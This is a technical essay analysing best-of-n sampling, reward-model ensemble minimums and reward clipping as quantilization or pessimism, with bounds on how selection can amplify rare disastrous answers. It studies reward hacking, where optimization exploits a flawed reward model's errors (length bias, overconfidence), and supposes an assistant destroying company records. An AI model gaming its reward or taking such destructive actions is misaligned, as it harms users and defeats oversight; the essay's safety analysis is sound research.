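# Best-of-n sampling, ensemble minimums and reward clipping read as quantilization or pessimism

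## The three practices and what would count as a guarantee

Best-of-n sampling, ensemble minimums and reward clipping are three techniques for getting better answers out of a language model using an automatic score. The score comes from a second model that imitates human judgement imperfectly, and each technique limits how much that model's errors can affect the final answer. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. An ensemble minimum replaces the single score with the lowest of several. Clipping ignores any part of a score above a cap.

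All three practices are simple enough to use without any theory, but theorists have interpreted them formally, mainly as quantilization or pessimism. Quantilization is a proposal from AI safety research for choosing good actions without insisting on the very best, and pessimism is a principle for learning from limited data. A short formula also gives the distance between the answers best-of-n returns and the model's ordinary ones. These interpretations come with theorems. A theorem can look like a safety guarantee, but whether it is one depends on its assumptions and on how large its numbers are.

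### The model, the score and what people want

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and produces an answer by drawing from that distribution. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and a million draws will include some very odd ones. The base model, also called the reference policy or the base distribution, is the model from which a developer draws candidate answers before any selection.

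The score comes from a reward model. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons and train a model to predict them. In the usual method, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

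$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance. The fit depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to all of their scores doesn't change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, which matters when someone caps scores at a fixed number or takes the lower of two reward models' scores.

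Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison that shows the kind of data a reward model learns from. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One system answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that things can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer and more cautious. A single comparison cannot show which of these features led to the preference. Only a large and varied set of comparisons could separate their effects, and only if some answers have some of these features without the others.

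The proxy reward is the score that a developer optimizes, and the true reward is the quality that people want. Raising the proxy reward usually raises the true reward at first. Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, is raising the proxy reward so far that the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. To avoid paying for many human labels, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. Many later experiments copy this design.

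A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail when a developer uses it to select high-scoring answers. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As the developer selects harder, the result depends more on the model's errors on a few extreme answers and less on its average error.

### When length passes for quality

Length is a well-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that scores from reward models for three sets of comparisons rose with the number of tokens in an answer. They then trained language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in score remained.

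They also tried selection with no reward model, returning the longest of eight sampled answers. On WebGPT this raised average length to 141 tokens but brought no improvement, with language-model judges preferring the longer answers to ordinary ones 48% of the time. The longest answers won 57% of comparisons on technical questions from Stack Exchange and 52% on assistant dialogues, though the judges may have had a length bias of their own. Length does carry some information about quality, which is presumably how it came to influence the scores, but selecting for it helps on some sets of prompts and not on others.

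The direction of the error has since become harder to predict. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a correct and an incorrect answer to school mathematics problems, then had a language model pad the correct answer from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model did no better than chance on the unpadded answers but picked the correct one at a high rate once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, erred the other way and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

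### The three procedures

Best-of-n draws n answers to a prompt independently from the base model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest scorer. The example code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses n = 16 by default. The method does not change the base model's parameters, so it works even for a customer who can only send prompts to someone else's model. The guide also describes using the winning answers as training examples for the next version of the model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, still describe best-of-n as widely used, though they and others dispute how close to optimal it is. Anthropic has tried it as well. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes the company on experiments in which researchers sampled several independent trains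 of thought and selected one by vote, with a second model or with a learned scoring function.

The ensemble minimum changes only the score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) usually train five reward models on the same data. The models differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the part that outputs the score and the order of the training examples. Each answer's reward, for best-of-n or reinforcement learning, is the lowest of its five scores. Coste and colleagues call this worst-case optimization. They argue that a policy (any rule for producing answers) cannot benefit from an inflated score as long as at least one of the five models does not overestimate the true reward. They compare it with two milder rules. The first uses the mean of the five scores, which a single badly inflated score can still raise.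 The second subtracts from the mean a penalty proportional to the variance among the five.

Reward clipping belongs mostly to reinforcement learning, where the size of a reward affects how much training changes the model. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, test several versions. The simplest replaces the reward r with min(r, 5.0), so an answer scoring 9 earns no more than one scoring 5. Another keeps rewards within one standard deviation of their running average. Saturating functions limit rewards smoothly. Fu and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer and pass the difference through an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply at first and levels off below 1. They distrust large rewards because very high scores can stop tracking real quality and because they destabilize the critic, the part of the training system that learns to predict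 future reward.

### Measuring how far selection moves the model

The two standard measures compare the distribution of answers before and after selection. The density ratio of an answer is how many times more likely it is after selection than under the base model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over answers drawn from the selected distribution.

Suppose the base model gives a short answer 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time, and the reward model always scores the long one higher. A developer runs best-of-8. All eight draws come out short with probability 0.9⁸, which is 43%. In the other 57% of cases at least one long answer turns up and wins. The density ratio of the long answer is 0.570/0.100, or 5.70, and that of the short answer is 0.430/0.900, or 0.478. The KL divergence weights the logarithms by how often each answer appears after selection:

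$$0.570 \times \ln 5.70 + 0.430 \times \ln 0.478 \approx 0.67$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero when selection changes nothing. The most extreme best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues, with n = 60,000, reached about 10 nats. Because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over all answers, it can stay small even when the ratio for one rare answer is large.

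### Quantilization and pessimism

A quantilizer ranks the possible answers by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to each answer's probability under the base model. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the rule for AI systems whose stated goals leave out things their operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her theorem that with q = 0.1 the quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution.

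Pessimism means using a lower estimate of the reward wherever the data leave it uncertain. The principle comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try things out. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply it to choosing among sampled answers. They bound the regret, which is the true reward lost compared with a chosen good policy. The bound depends on coverage, which is how much probability the base model gives to the answers that policy would choose.

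### Three tests for a usable guarantee

A theorem about any of these practices can be correct without helping the person running the system. Whether it helps depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Can anyone check its assumptions?
2. Is the bound informative at the settings people use?
3. Would a developer who accepted it do anything different?

Checking a reward model is hard because the natural test uses ordinary answers, while selection returns unusual ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model with an added penalty on length. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the problem to another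 feature, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The tester has to examine what the optimized model produces and track several features at once. The ensemble minimum relies on at least one reward model in five not overestimating, and this condition is hard to check for the same reason, since it has to hold for whichever answers the optimization finds.

A bound on the loss is informative only if it is smaller than the largest possible loss. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a theorem limiting the loss to 1.3 holds for every method. A bound that is tight for a small number of draws may also be worthless for a large number, or the reverse, and the numbers used vary widely. Working code draws 16 answers, and Singhal and colleagues drew eight. Researchers who want to provoke overoptimization draw many more. Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500, which took roughly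 700 GPU-hours for a thousand prompts.

The obvious developer decision to change is the choice of n, and one recent method determines it. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from logged prompts, each with one answer and its observed true reward. For each prompt, the method draws more answers from the base model and counts how many score below the logged one. This count is enough to estimate the logged answer's density ratio under best-of-n without access to the model's internal probabilities, and the method uses that ratio to estimate the average true reward for any candidate n. It then computes a lower confidence limit on each n's improvement over the base model, adjusted for comparing several values of n, and chooses the n with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, it chooses n = 1, which is the base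 model itself. With enough data, the chosen n does no worse than the base model with a probability the developer sets in advance.

This "no-harm guarantee" does well on all three questions. It relies mainly on data a developer can collect, its experiments go up to n = 256, and it produces a number they can put directly into the code. But it becomes less precise as n grows, because the logs contain few of the answers that heavy selection favours. It also concerns the average, so it offers little protection against a failure too rare to appear in the logs.

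### A disaster once in a million samples

A safety guarantee would be most valuable against rare failures, and a single example lets us compare the different bounds. In this example, a base model gives a disastrous answer once in a million samples. An answer is disastrous if its true reward is so low that it outweighs a great many good answers, as when an assistant with access to a company's records deletes them. A developer runs best-of-n on this model with n = 64, which is four times the default in the guide's code and far below the extremes researchers have tried.

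Ordinary testing would probably miss such an answer. A person who read 100,000 sampled answers would have about a 90% chance of finding none like it. Because these answers are so rare, the comparisons used to train the reward model very likely contain no example of one, and the developer does not know what score it would get. The score may be low, in which case another of the 64 candidates will nearly always beat it. Or the answer may have a feature that the reward model overrates, in which case it is selected every time it is drawn. The developer cannot tell which is true, so a useful guarantee must cover the second case.

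## Where the three practices came from

The researchers who introduced these practices were working on immediate problems, such as dull chatbot replies and video games with very different scoring scales, rather than trying to prevent a disaster that occurs once in a million samples. Their motives matter because a theorem's guarantee applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. Developers who build a practice around a theorem have a reason to make those assumptions hold. If they chose the practice for other reasons, someone has to check whether the assumptions hold.

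Calling best-of-n a form of quantilization, or an ensemble minimum a form of pessimism, may suggest that the theory came first, that it led developers to adopt the practice, or that developers later changed the practice because of it. Dates can settle the first claim, and the original papers contain good evidence on the second. Testing the third requires knowing what developers did once the theorems were available.

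MIRI announced Taylor's quantilizer paper in November 2015, ahead of a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. The formal theory of pessimism came about five years later. Theorists had already argued that pessimism is important when the data cover only some of the possible choices. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) added a proof that, for decision problems with a certain linear structure, a pessimistic algorithm does as well as any algorithm could with the same data, up to factors that grow with the size of the problem and the number of steps.

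### Clipping began with Atari scores

Reward clipping is older than both theories. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on seven Atari games with the same network design and settings. Because the games score on different scales, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This limited the size of the error derivatives, which determine how far each training step moves the network's parameters, and made it easier to use one learning rate for every game. In a 2015 version of the work, according to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), Mnih's team clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to the 2013 rule when scores are whole numbers.

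The researchers wanted the Atari agents to raise the game score itself, and they judged the finished agents on the unmodified games, so there was no flawed reward model to exploit. Clipping therefore made the training reward less accurate. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Suppose an agent can hit either ten targets worth 1 point each or one target worth 1,000. After clipping, the first option earns 10 and the second earns 1, so the agent learns to prefer the first, even though it scores 990 fewer points in the actual game.

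When a developer clips the output of a reward model, by contrast, a very high score may be an error. Fu and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting large rewards. One, the stability of the critic, resembles the motive for clipping in Atari. The other, that very high scores can stop tracking quality, has no counterpart in Atari, where the score was correct by definition. Pessimism could at most explain the clipping of reward models. It can't have caused the clipping in Atari, which came two years before Taylor's paper and seven years before the optimality proof. Language-model developers may have taken the habit from work on game-playing agents, but similar code doesn't prove that they did, and capping a number is an obvious thing to try.

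### Best-of-n began as a cure for dull replies

Drawing several answers and keeping one predates the use of reward models for language models. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, January 2020) describes Google's Meena chatbot, which used a version called sample-and-rank. The researchers wanted to fix chatbots' bland replies. Beam search, a common way of generating text, builds a reply token by token while keeping a short list of the most probable partial replies, and they found its results repetitive and dull. When they asked their model "Why do you like the ocean?", seven of the ten best replies from beam search were variants of "I don't like the ocean, I love it", and the other three asked why the user didn't like it.

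Sample-and-rank draws several replies independently and returns the one to which the model gives the highest probability. Adiwardana and colleagues normally drew 20 candidates, which gave better replies than a single draw, but drawing 400 made the replies less sensible. They presented the method as a simple alternative to more elaborate ones, including reranking schemes that other dialogue researchers had published in 2016 and 2017. Three months later, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) compared it with beam search and other ways of generating a reply. Researchers had reasons to recommend the method without relying on a safety theory.

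The version with a reward model appears in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), released by OpenAI that September. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, mainly by reinforcement learning. They used best-of-n, which they called an "(inefficient) optimization technique", to test how well different scores held up under heavy optimization. They compared their own reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Best-of-n suited the test because it depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so scores on different scales can be compared fairly. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post and had people judge the highest-scoring ones. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level when summaries were selected by ROUGE than when they were selected by the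 reward models.

The study therefore used best-of-n as a test instrument to measure overoptimization, among other things. A footnote gives the formula for its KL divergence from the base model, without a source, alongside a comparison with reinforcement learning. At the same average reward, people found the two methods' summaries about equally good, but reinforcement learning had moved the model further from the base model.

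Stiennon and colleagues used an argument close to pessimism for reinforcement learning, but did not apply it to best-of-n. They subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew as the trained model moved away from the original one. One stated purpose was to keep the trained model from producing summaries too different from those the reward model had seen in training. For this penalty they cite an earlier paper on learning from a fixed batch of recorded conversations, which is an offline reinforcement learning problem.

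In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used best-of-n as the main method for a system that answered questions with the help of a text-based web browser. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model. They describe best-of-n as an alternative that needs no further training but uses more computation when someone asks a question. For a fixed computing budget, some sampling was usually worthwhile, but past a certain point it was better to use a larger model. They therefore increased n with model size, from 4 for the smallest model to 16 and then 64 for the largest.

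Nakano and colleagues suggest four possible reasons why best-of-n beat reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts, it can visit more websites and judge them with hindsight, and it has no training settings to tune. The fourth is that most of the reward model's training comparisons came from models sampled in the ordinary way or with best-of-n, which may have made the reward model harder for best-of-n to exploit. This is in effect an argument that the score is more reliable where the data coverage is better, but they offer it as a guess about a result they already had.

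Meta used best-of-n sampling to make training data. For *Llama 2* (2023), its researchers drew several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and trained the model on those answers. They measured the potential gain as the difference between the highest and median rewards among the samples. In the early rounds, they optimized against the reward model only in this way. They ran the procedure only on the largest model, then used its selected answers to train the smaller ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same step with 10 to 30 candidates. Both times, Meta's researchers cite earlier work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic as the precedent.

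The summarization and WebGPT papers do not cite Taylor. Gao and colleagues did cite her in 2022, in a list of proposed remedies for overoptimization in general. They took the KL formula from the summarization paper but did not connect quantilizers with best-of-n. Gao's two coauthors, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, had also worked on WebGPT. So by 2022 at the latest, people who had helped establish best-of-n knew of Taylor's paper, and in print they treated quantilization as a separate remedy.

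Design choices are better evidence than citations here. Anyone relying on Taylor's bound, which is a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, would want to keep that distribution safe and would choose the strength of selection from the multiple they could tolerate. Meta's researchers found that the best sampling temperature for drawing between 10 and 100 answers from their trained chat model was 1.2 to 1.3. Temperature controls how often a model draws unlikely tokens, and a temperature of 1 leaves its probabilities unchanged. At 1.25, a token with a probability of one in a thousand can become up to four times as likely. Raising the temperature makes sense for someone looking for the highest score in the batch, but it is a risk for someone relying on Taylor's bound, because it makes rare answers more common before selection begins and so could raise the base distribution's expected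 cost.

This way of thinking shows little sign of having changed. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (November 2026) still introduces the method as a trade-off between reward and the resources needed to generate more answers.

### Ensemble users already had a conservative argument

The ensemble minimum has a closer connection with its theory. An early relative is clipped double Q-learning, from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). Many reinforcement learning systems estimate the future reward of each action and favour the actions with the highest estimates. Because the estimates contain errors, these systems are more likely to favour actions they overestimate, and they then learn from those overestimates. The 2018 method keeps two estimates and trains on the lower one. ("Clipped" here means that one estimate caps the other, not that rewards are capped.)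 It builds on Double Q-learning, an older method with two estimates, which reduced the overestimation in the 2018 tests but did not remove it.

Taking the minimum also favours states whose estimates vary less. If two independent estimates follow the same normal distribution, the lower one falls on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean. A standard deviation of 1 therefore lowers an option's score by an average of 0.56 points, and a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers it by less than 0.06. Between two options with the same average estimate, the minimum favours the less uncertain one. The 2018 paper described this effect, which is most of the informal case for pessimism, more than two years before the optimality proof.

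In offline reinforcement learning, practice also came before theory. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* lists several pessimistic methods from earlier in 2020 that had already worked in experiments, and its proof gave a strong reason for using pessimism.

Coste and colleagues drew on this tradition when they applied ensembles to reward models in 2023. They start from the finding in other areas of machine learning that combining several estimators makes the result more robust. They cite two offline reinforcement learning methods and one imitation learning method for the rule that subtracts a penalty for disagreement, and two textbooks on mathematical optimization for the minimum. They do not mention the 2018 method or the 2020 proof, and they do not cite Taylor. They also had practical reasons, since the minimum has no settings to tune and training five copies of an existing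 reward model takes far less compute than pretraining a larger one.

The users of ensembles said they wanted to stop a policy from exploiting a reward model that overestimates, which is also the concern of the theory of pessimism. The theory is therefore less of an after-the-fact explanation for ensembles than for best-of-n. Ensemble users had a conservative argument from the start and knew of earlier methods built on it, although nothing in their citations suggests that the optimality proof influenced them. Early users of best-of-n wanted better answers for a given amount of compute, or a way to test a metric. Other people proposed that best-of-n limits harm by staying near the base model, and Huang, Block and colleagues did not analyse it in terms of pessimism until 2025.

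### Coming first is not the same as causing

The table gives the dates of each practice's early form. Best-of-n is the only practice for which the answer depends on the theory one has in mind.

| Practice | Early use | Was Taylor's paper (2015) earlier? | Was the optimality proof for pessimism (2020) earlier? | Evidence that theory led to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | Atari games, 2013 | No | No | Ruled out by the dates |
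| Best-of-n with a reward model | Summaries, September 2020 | Yes, by nearly five years | No, by three months | None in the stated motives, citations or design |
| Minimum over several reward models | Instruction following, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Some for earlier pessimistic methods, none for the proof |

Taylor's lead of nearly five years over best-of-n is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because dialogue researchers were publishing reranking methods within a year or two of her paper, for reasons of their own. Quantilization itself was also found without her. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes that Mishra and colleagues "independently rediscovered" it in 2017. They were working on planning, where a system tries out possible actions in a learned model of the world and ranks them by how well they seem to turn out. That ranking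 is only as good as the learned model, so it acts as a proxy reward. Carey adds that they did not analyse in much detail why the approach succeeds. Since they found the rule while solving a planning problem, another group could easily have found best-of-n while trying to improve a chatbot.

### Missing citations are weak evidence

Carey does not say how he knows that the rediscovery was independent. The obvious evidence would be a missing citation, but that is weak evidence because people leave out sources they have read, forget where they found an idea, or learn it in conversation. They also tend not to cite anything for a method that takes one line to describe.

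This is a real possibility for best-of-n, because its early users were close to the field in which Taylor worked. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, led the team behind the summarization paper, which lists long-term concerns about misaligned AI among its motivations. He also helped suggest the WebGPT project. The WebGPT team thanks Carl Shulman and Owen Cotton-Barratt, both known for work on risks from advanced AI, for comments on drafts. It cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a science fiction novel when discussing what a more capable system might do with web access. Several of these people may well have known about quantilizers in 2020.

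A citation would not have proved that a theory influenced a practice, because people can know about a theory without acting on it. Gao and colleagues, for example, cite Taylor without using her result. A design document that mentions her bound, or a value of n derived from it, would be better evidence, but neither appears in these papers. The dates alone rule out the theories as the original cause of reward clipping. For best-of-n, the reasons its users gave and the settings they chose both point to cost and quality, and it would take private records to show that quantilization also played a part.

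## Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n does not seem to have come from Taylor's work, but a limit like the one she proved for quantilizers applies to it. If the base model gives a disastrous answer with probability e, best-of-n gives one with probability at most n times e, however badly the reward model ranks the answers. At the same limit, a quantilizer gets a higher average proxy reward than best-of-n, which follows from a second theorem of Taylor's.

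### How a quantilizer chooses

The top fraction from which a q-quantilizer samples is a share of the base model's probability, not of the number of possible answers. If the cut falls partway through an answer's probability, only the part above the cut counts. Suppose a base model can give just four answers, and q is 0.2:

| Answer, highest proxy reward first | Probability under the base model | Probability under the 0.2-quantilizer | Density ratio |
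|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| C | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| D | 60% | 0% | 0 |

A and B fit inside the top 20% and become five times as likely. Together they use 15 of the 20 percentage points, so C gets the other 5, which happens to leave its probability unchanged. D never appears. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the base model, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a rule that always returns the highest-scoring answer.

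MIRI presented quantilization as a precise form of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. In its announcement, MIRI discusses an old objection to satisficing, which is that a satisficer might build a ruthless maximizer because that would get a good enough result. A quantilizer is less free to do this, because its probability of choosing a strange option is at most a fixed multiple of that option's probability under the base distribution.

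### Taylor's bound on cost

Let p(a) be the probability of answer a under the base model and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An answer fully inside the top fraction has Q(a) = p(a)/q, an answer on the cut has at most that, and every other answer has zero. So Q(a) is never more than p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all answers gives Taylor's bound:

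$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base model's. If a disaster has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, the expected cost is the probability of a disaster. So if the base model gives one disaster in a million answers, a 0.1-quantilizer gives at most ten in a million. The proof assumes nothing about the proxy reward except that it puts the answers in order.

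The quantilizer's cost bound relies on costs never being negative. Suppose 1% of answers do 100 units of harm that the reward model misses, another 1% do 100 units of good that it also misses, and the rest do neither. The base model's expected cost is zero, so the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer, which is ten times that cost, is also zero. But if the harmful answers score highest and the beneficial ones lowest, the quantilizer returns a harmful answer 10% of the time and never a beneficial one, so its expected cost is 10.

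Carey worked out how the guarantee changes under other assumptions about what the proxy reward leaves out. If hidden harms and hidden benefits can both be arbitrarily large, the only rule with any guarantee is to copy the base distribution. If hidden benefits are unlimited but the hidden harm from any one answer is capped, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base distribution or always taking the top-scoring answer, depending on the numbers. Quantilizing has the best guarantee when an answer's true value can be far below its score but not far above it. This seems to describe an assistant with access to a company's records, which can destroy far more in a single reply than it could create.

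### Why no other rule scores higher under the same bound

A developer may want expected cost to be at most 1/q times the base model's for every non-negative cost function. Taylor's second theorem shows that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of all selection rules that meet this requirement.

The proof first shows that no answer's density ratio, its new probability divided by its original probability p(a), can exceed 1/q. If one did, a cost function that puts all the cost on that answer would break the limit, because the expected cost would be multiplied by that ratio. The developer doesn't know the cost function and can't rule this one out. Under this cap, a rule earns the most proxy reward by giving the top-scoring answer its full allowance of p(a)/q, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what the quantilizer does.

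Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why a method that looks cautious can still fail to prevent harm. A developer might subtract from each answer's proxy reward a penalty for being improbable under the base model, and return the answer with the highest total. This rule still tends to return the same answer every time. If that answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half under the base model, the base model produces it about once in 10⁶⁰ draws. Always returning it makes it about 10⁶⁰ times likelier, so if it is harmful, the base model's low average harm offers no protection.

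The theorem applies when all we know about the cost is that it is never negative and that its average under the base model is acceptable. Someone who knows more may be able to do better. In a 2023 question listed in the LessWrong entry *Quantilization*, Alex Altair asks why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution. Sampling between the 80th and 90th percentiles makes no answer more than ten times likelier, so it has the same cost bound as a 0.1-quantilizer, but its average percentile is 0.85 instead of 0.95. Giving up that proxy reward makes sense only if the costly answers are concentrated at the very top. This is quite plausible with a flawed reward model, but it is an extra assumption about where the errors are, which the theorem doesn't make.

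### The same cap for best-of-n

To find the density ratio under best-of-n, give each answer a percentile F, the probability that a random draw from the base model scores no higher. Leave ties aside for now. The percentiles of the n draws are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of them is at most F only if all n are, which has probability Fⁿ. The derivative of Fⁿ compares the probability that best-of-n gives to answers near F with the probability that the base model gives them:

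$$\text{density ratio at percentile } F = nF^{\,n-1} \le n$$

The ratio reaches n only at the top, where F = 1. For n = 64, it is 34 at the 99th percentile and 2.5 at the 95th. It is less than 1 below roughly the 94th percentile, so selection makes most answers less likely.

Ties are common in practice, since a reward model may round its scores or simply mark answers right or wrong. Schweisthal and colleagues cover them by using two percentiles, one counting draws that score strictly lower than the answer and one that also counts draws with an equal score. If F⁻ is the strict percentile and the procedure breaks ties at random, the density ratio is

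$$\frac{F^n - (F^-)^n}{F - F^-}$$

In the earlier example with short and long answers, the long answer has F⁻ = 0.9 and F = 1, so with n = 8 the formula again gives 5.70. This ratio is the average of the tie-free ratio over the interval from F⁻ to F, so it can't exceed n either.

A shorter argument for the cap does without percentiles. Best-of-n returns one of its n draws, so it can return a disaster only if at least one draw is a disaster. If e is the probability of a disaster on a single draw, then

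$$P(\text{disaster}) \le 1-(1-e)^n \le ne$$

In the running example, e is one in a million and n is 64, which gives 63.998 in a million, or about 64. Best-of-64 reaches this figure when the reward model scores disasters above everything else, because it then returns a disaster whenever it draws one.

The same limit would hold however the winner was chosen, even if an enemy of the developer picked it by hand from the 64 answers, as long as the draws came independently from the base model. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model has no such automatic limit, because training can raise the probability of a rare answer until the model gives it nearly every time.

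How close best-of-64 comes to the limit depends on how high the reward model ranks the disasters. The table gives disasters per million answers for best-of-64 and for the quantilizer with the same cap, which keeps the top 1/64 of answers.

| Where disasters rank by proxy reward | Best-of-64 | 1/64-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Above all other answers | 64 | 64 |
| At the 99th percentile | 34 | 64 |
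| At the 95th percentile | 2.5 | 0 |
| At the 90th percentile | 0.08 | 0 |
| Evenly across all percentiles | 1 | 1 |

If the reward model scores disastrous answers no differently from other answers, selection doesn't change how often they occur. Selection makes them more frequent only when the reward model tends to score them higher, and the cap limits the increase.

The cap is of little use at the large values of n that researchers choose to provoke overoptimization. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance in a single draw, the limit on its probability is 1.2% with the 12,500 draws that Coste and colleagues used, and 5.8% with the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues used. These limits apply to each answer, so a service that gives millions of answers has to multiply them by the number of answers to get the limit on the expected number of disasters.

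### The quantilizer's advantage at an equal cap

Best-of-10 sampling and the 0.1-quantilizer both make any answer at most ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The quantilizer's answers are spread evenly between the 0.9 and 1 percentiles of that distribution, ranked by reward, so their average percentile is 0.95. Best-of-10 returns the highest of ten independent samples, whose average percentile is 10/11, or about 0.909.

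Taylor's second theorem predicts this gap. The quantilizer makes every answer in the top tenth 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, which is the maximum allowed. Best-of-10 reaches that ratio only for the very best answer, so some of its probability has to go to answers below the top tenth. In 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰), none of the ten draws comes from the top tenth, and best-of-10 returns an answer the quantilizer never would.

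The 0.1-quantilizer's average proxy reward is at least as high as best-of-10's on any increasing scale the developer puts on the scores, not just when reward is measured by percentile. Under a cap of 10, no rule can return an answer from the top 1% more than 10% of the time, or one from the top 5% more than 50% of the time. The 0.1-quantilizer reaches every such limit at once, while best-of-10 returns a top 1% answer 9.6% of the time and a top 5% answer 40% of the time.

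Best-of-n needs almost twice the cap to match the quantilizer's average percentile. Its average percentile is n/(n+1), which reaches 0.95 at n = 19, where the worst-case rate in the running example is 19 disasters per million instead of 10. In general, best-of-n has the same average percentile as a quantilizer with cap M when n = 2M − 1.

### More samples without a higher cap

An exact quantilizer requires the score that marks the top fraction q, and this score differs from prompt to prompt. A practical version estimates it from a sample. The developer draws n answers and returns one at random from the k with the highest scores. Best-of-n is the case k = 1.

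Choosing at random from the top k of N draws has a density ratio of at most N/k. If each draw has probability e of being a disaster, N draws contain Ne disasters on average. The procedure returns each of the top k draws with probability 1/k and never returns the rest, so the probability of returning a disaster is at most Ne/k. For example, choosing at random from the top 10 of 640 answers has the same cap as best-of-64.

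Holding the cap at 10 and increasing the number of samples shows what the extra computation buys:

| Procedure | Samples | Cap | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.909 |
| Random choice from the top 2 of 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.929 |
| Random choice from the top 10 of 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.946 |
| Exact 0.1-quantilizer | – | 10 | 0.950 |

Ten times the computation raises the average percentile by less than four points, which is a good reason to stay with best-of-n when computation is limited. The top-k rule makes more sense when samples are plentiful and choosing the highest-scoring one might rely too heavily on the reward model.

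Sriraman and Block derived this rule differently, without citing Taylor. They looked for the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus a penalty. The penalty is the largest possible reward multiplied by the average amount, under the base model, by which the density ratio exceeds a chosen number M. Once an answer's ratio reaches M, moving more probability onto it increases the penalty by as much as the best possible answer could increase the reward, so exceeding M never improves the objective. The solution gives the top-scoring 1/M of answers a ratio of M and everything else zero, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

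To approximate the quantilizer, they draw N answers and choose at random from the top N/M, rounded up. They prove that the probability of any set of answers differs from its probability under the exact quantilizer by at most 1/N (the total variation distance). This bound is useful for common answers but not for rare ones, since even with N = 1,000 it would allow an extra 1,000 disasters per million. The N/k cap is much tighter for the running example.

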